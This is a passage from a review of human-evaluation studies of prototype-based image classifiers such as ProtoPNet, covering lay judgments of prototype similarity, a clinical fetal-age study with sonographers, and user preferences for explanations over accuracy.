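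### Following the sum without seeing the resemblance

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset and for relying on finely graded ratings, which people interpret differently. They also object that the rectangles HIVE drew around prototypes were misleading and that it didn't show people the activation values. The complaint about ratings applies to HIVE's questions about similarity and confidence, but not to the four-way task, where people choose a species. The complaint about activation values is stronger, because ProtoPNet uses them to determine the label.

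Davoodi and colleagues ran their own experiments, also on Mechanical Turk, with six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the strongly activated area. They asked people who had passed a qualification test whether a prototype shows a relevant part of the object, whether it resembles the region it matched in the new image, and which class the network predicted. For the last question, people saw the ten most activated prototypes, each with a class number and a relative confidence.

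| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People predicted ProtoPNet's output correctly 96% of the time, although they saw a resemblance in only two matches out of five. They could do this without looking at the pictures, by adding up the confidences for each class number and choosing the largest total. The result shows that ProtoPNet's last step is easy to follow, but not that people understand why the patches match.

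The last question was also easier because Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which the ten prototypes alone gave the network's usual prediction. On CUB, ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for 39%. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, so people saw three class numbers beside each one, and they guessed the prediction correctly less than half the time.

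Much of the gap between this result and ProtoPNet's 54.5% in HIVE comes from the type of task. Davoodi and colleagues asked people what the network had predicted and gave them the numbers, whereas Kim and colleagues asked which species was correct and left people to judge the matches themselves. Nauta and Seifert describe a small study with a similar split. Participants assigned a set of ProtoPNet's prototypes to the right class 98% of the time, but found only 27% of the prototypes totally useful for identifying that class.

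The two larger studies both conclude that people and networks judge similarity differently. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between people's ratings and the network's scores. Their evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker. In that analysis a negative correlation would indicate agreement, and they found −0.25 on one task and −0.52 on the other, neither statistically significant. The published p-values correspond to correlations over only ten points, presumably one for each prototype's rank, which is too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

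Noise and JPEG compression can create such disagreements artificially, but these participants saw ordinary photographs. Davoodi and colleagues point out that to classify an image correctly, a network only needs to place it closer to the right class's prototypes than to any others. On their set of seven animal classes, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype per class, even though the matched patches hardly resembled each other.

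### Clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Most participants in these studies were laypeople. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested an adapted ProtoPNet with nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one trainee obstetrician. The participants estimated the age of a fetus from an image of its head. The network divided ages from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, and the researchers removed its smaller weights so that four prototypes would account for an average of 80% of its reasoning, up from 42%.

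Each clinician judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at first, then with the network's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by using its estimates unchanged.

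The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. Two clinicians' errors fell by 7.1 days when they saw the explanations, and two others' rose by more than four. Clinicians who improved were more likely to call the explanations helpful (r = −0.74 between agreement and change in error), but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. One participant found that the heatmaps and boxes often had no visible connection to the test image.

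Confidence rose slightly in the last stage, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, while trust in the network did not change significantly. These results are hard to interpret because every clinician saw the explanations last, after practising twice. Ten people are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The participants were experts in ultrasound, but sonographers aren't trained to judge fetal age by eye. They normally measure the head and look up its size on a growth chart, so an explanation of the form "this looks like a 30-week fetus" didn't match their usual method. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that interpreting an unfamiliar display may have taken effort away from estimating the age.

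In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored ProtoPNet's prototypes for breast images, five of benign findings and five of malignant ones. They found the benign prototypes more clinically meaningful. Their review didn't test whether the explanations would improve a diagnosis.

### What people prefer and what they would give up

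People often like prototype explanations even when the benefit is uncertain. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound. The users saw mock-ups of heatmaps, similar training photographs, named concepts and matched prototypes, and 14 of them chose prototypes as a favourite. Several said that experienced birders also identify and explain birds part by part. Many found the heatmaps too coarse, and a common complaint was that they just highlighted the bird.

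Fourteen of the users, though not all the same ones, wanted explanations so that they could learn to identify birds themselves. Accept-or-reject and four-way tasks don't measure this kind of learning. Someone could still learn to look at a wing bar from a prototype that rarely exposes the app's mistakes. But one user pointed out that people could learn the wrong feature from a convincing explanation for a wrong label. The mock-ups also didn't show how Merlin really works, so the interviews are evidence of what people would like to see, not of how well they would use it.

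Kim and colleagues asked HIVE's participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. The average answer was 6.2 points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for self-driving cars. Most current matching classifiers lose less accuracy than any of these margins. ProtoQuant, for example, loses 0.6 to 3 points on ImageNet.

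Participants were answering a hypothetical question, however, and faced no consequences from the additional errors. Their preference also didn't depend on having used the explanations well. Before answering, they had learned their scores on the main task, and their average rating of their own understanding had dropped from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.
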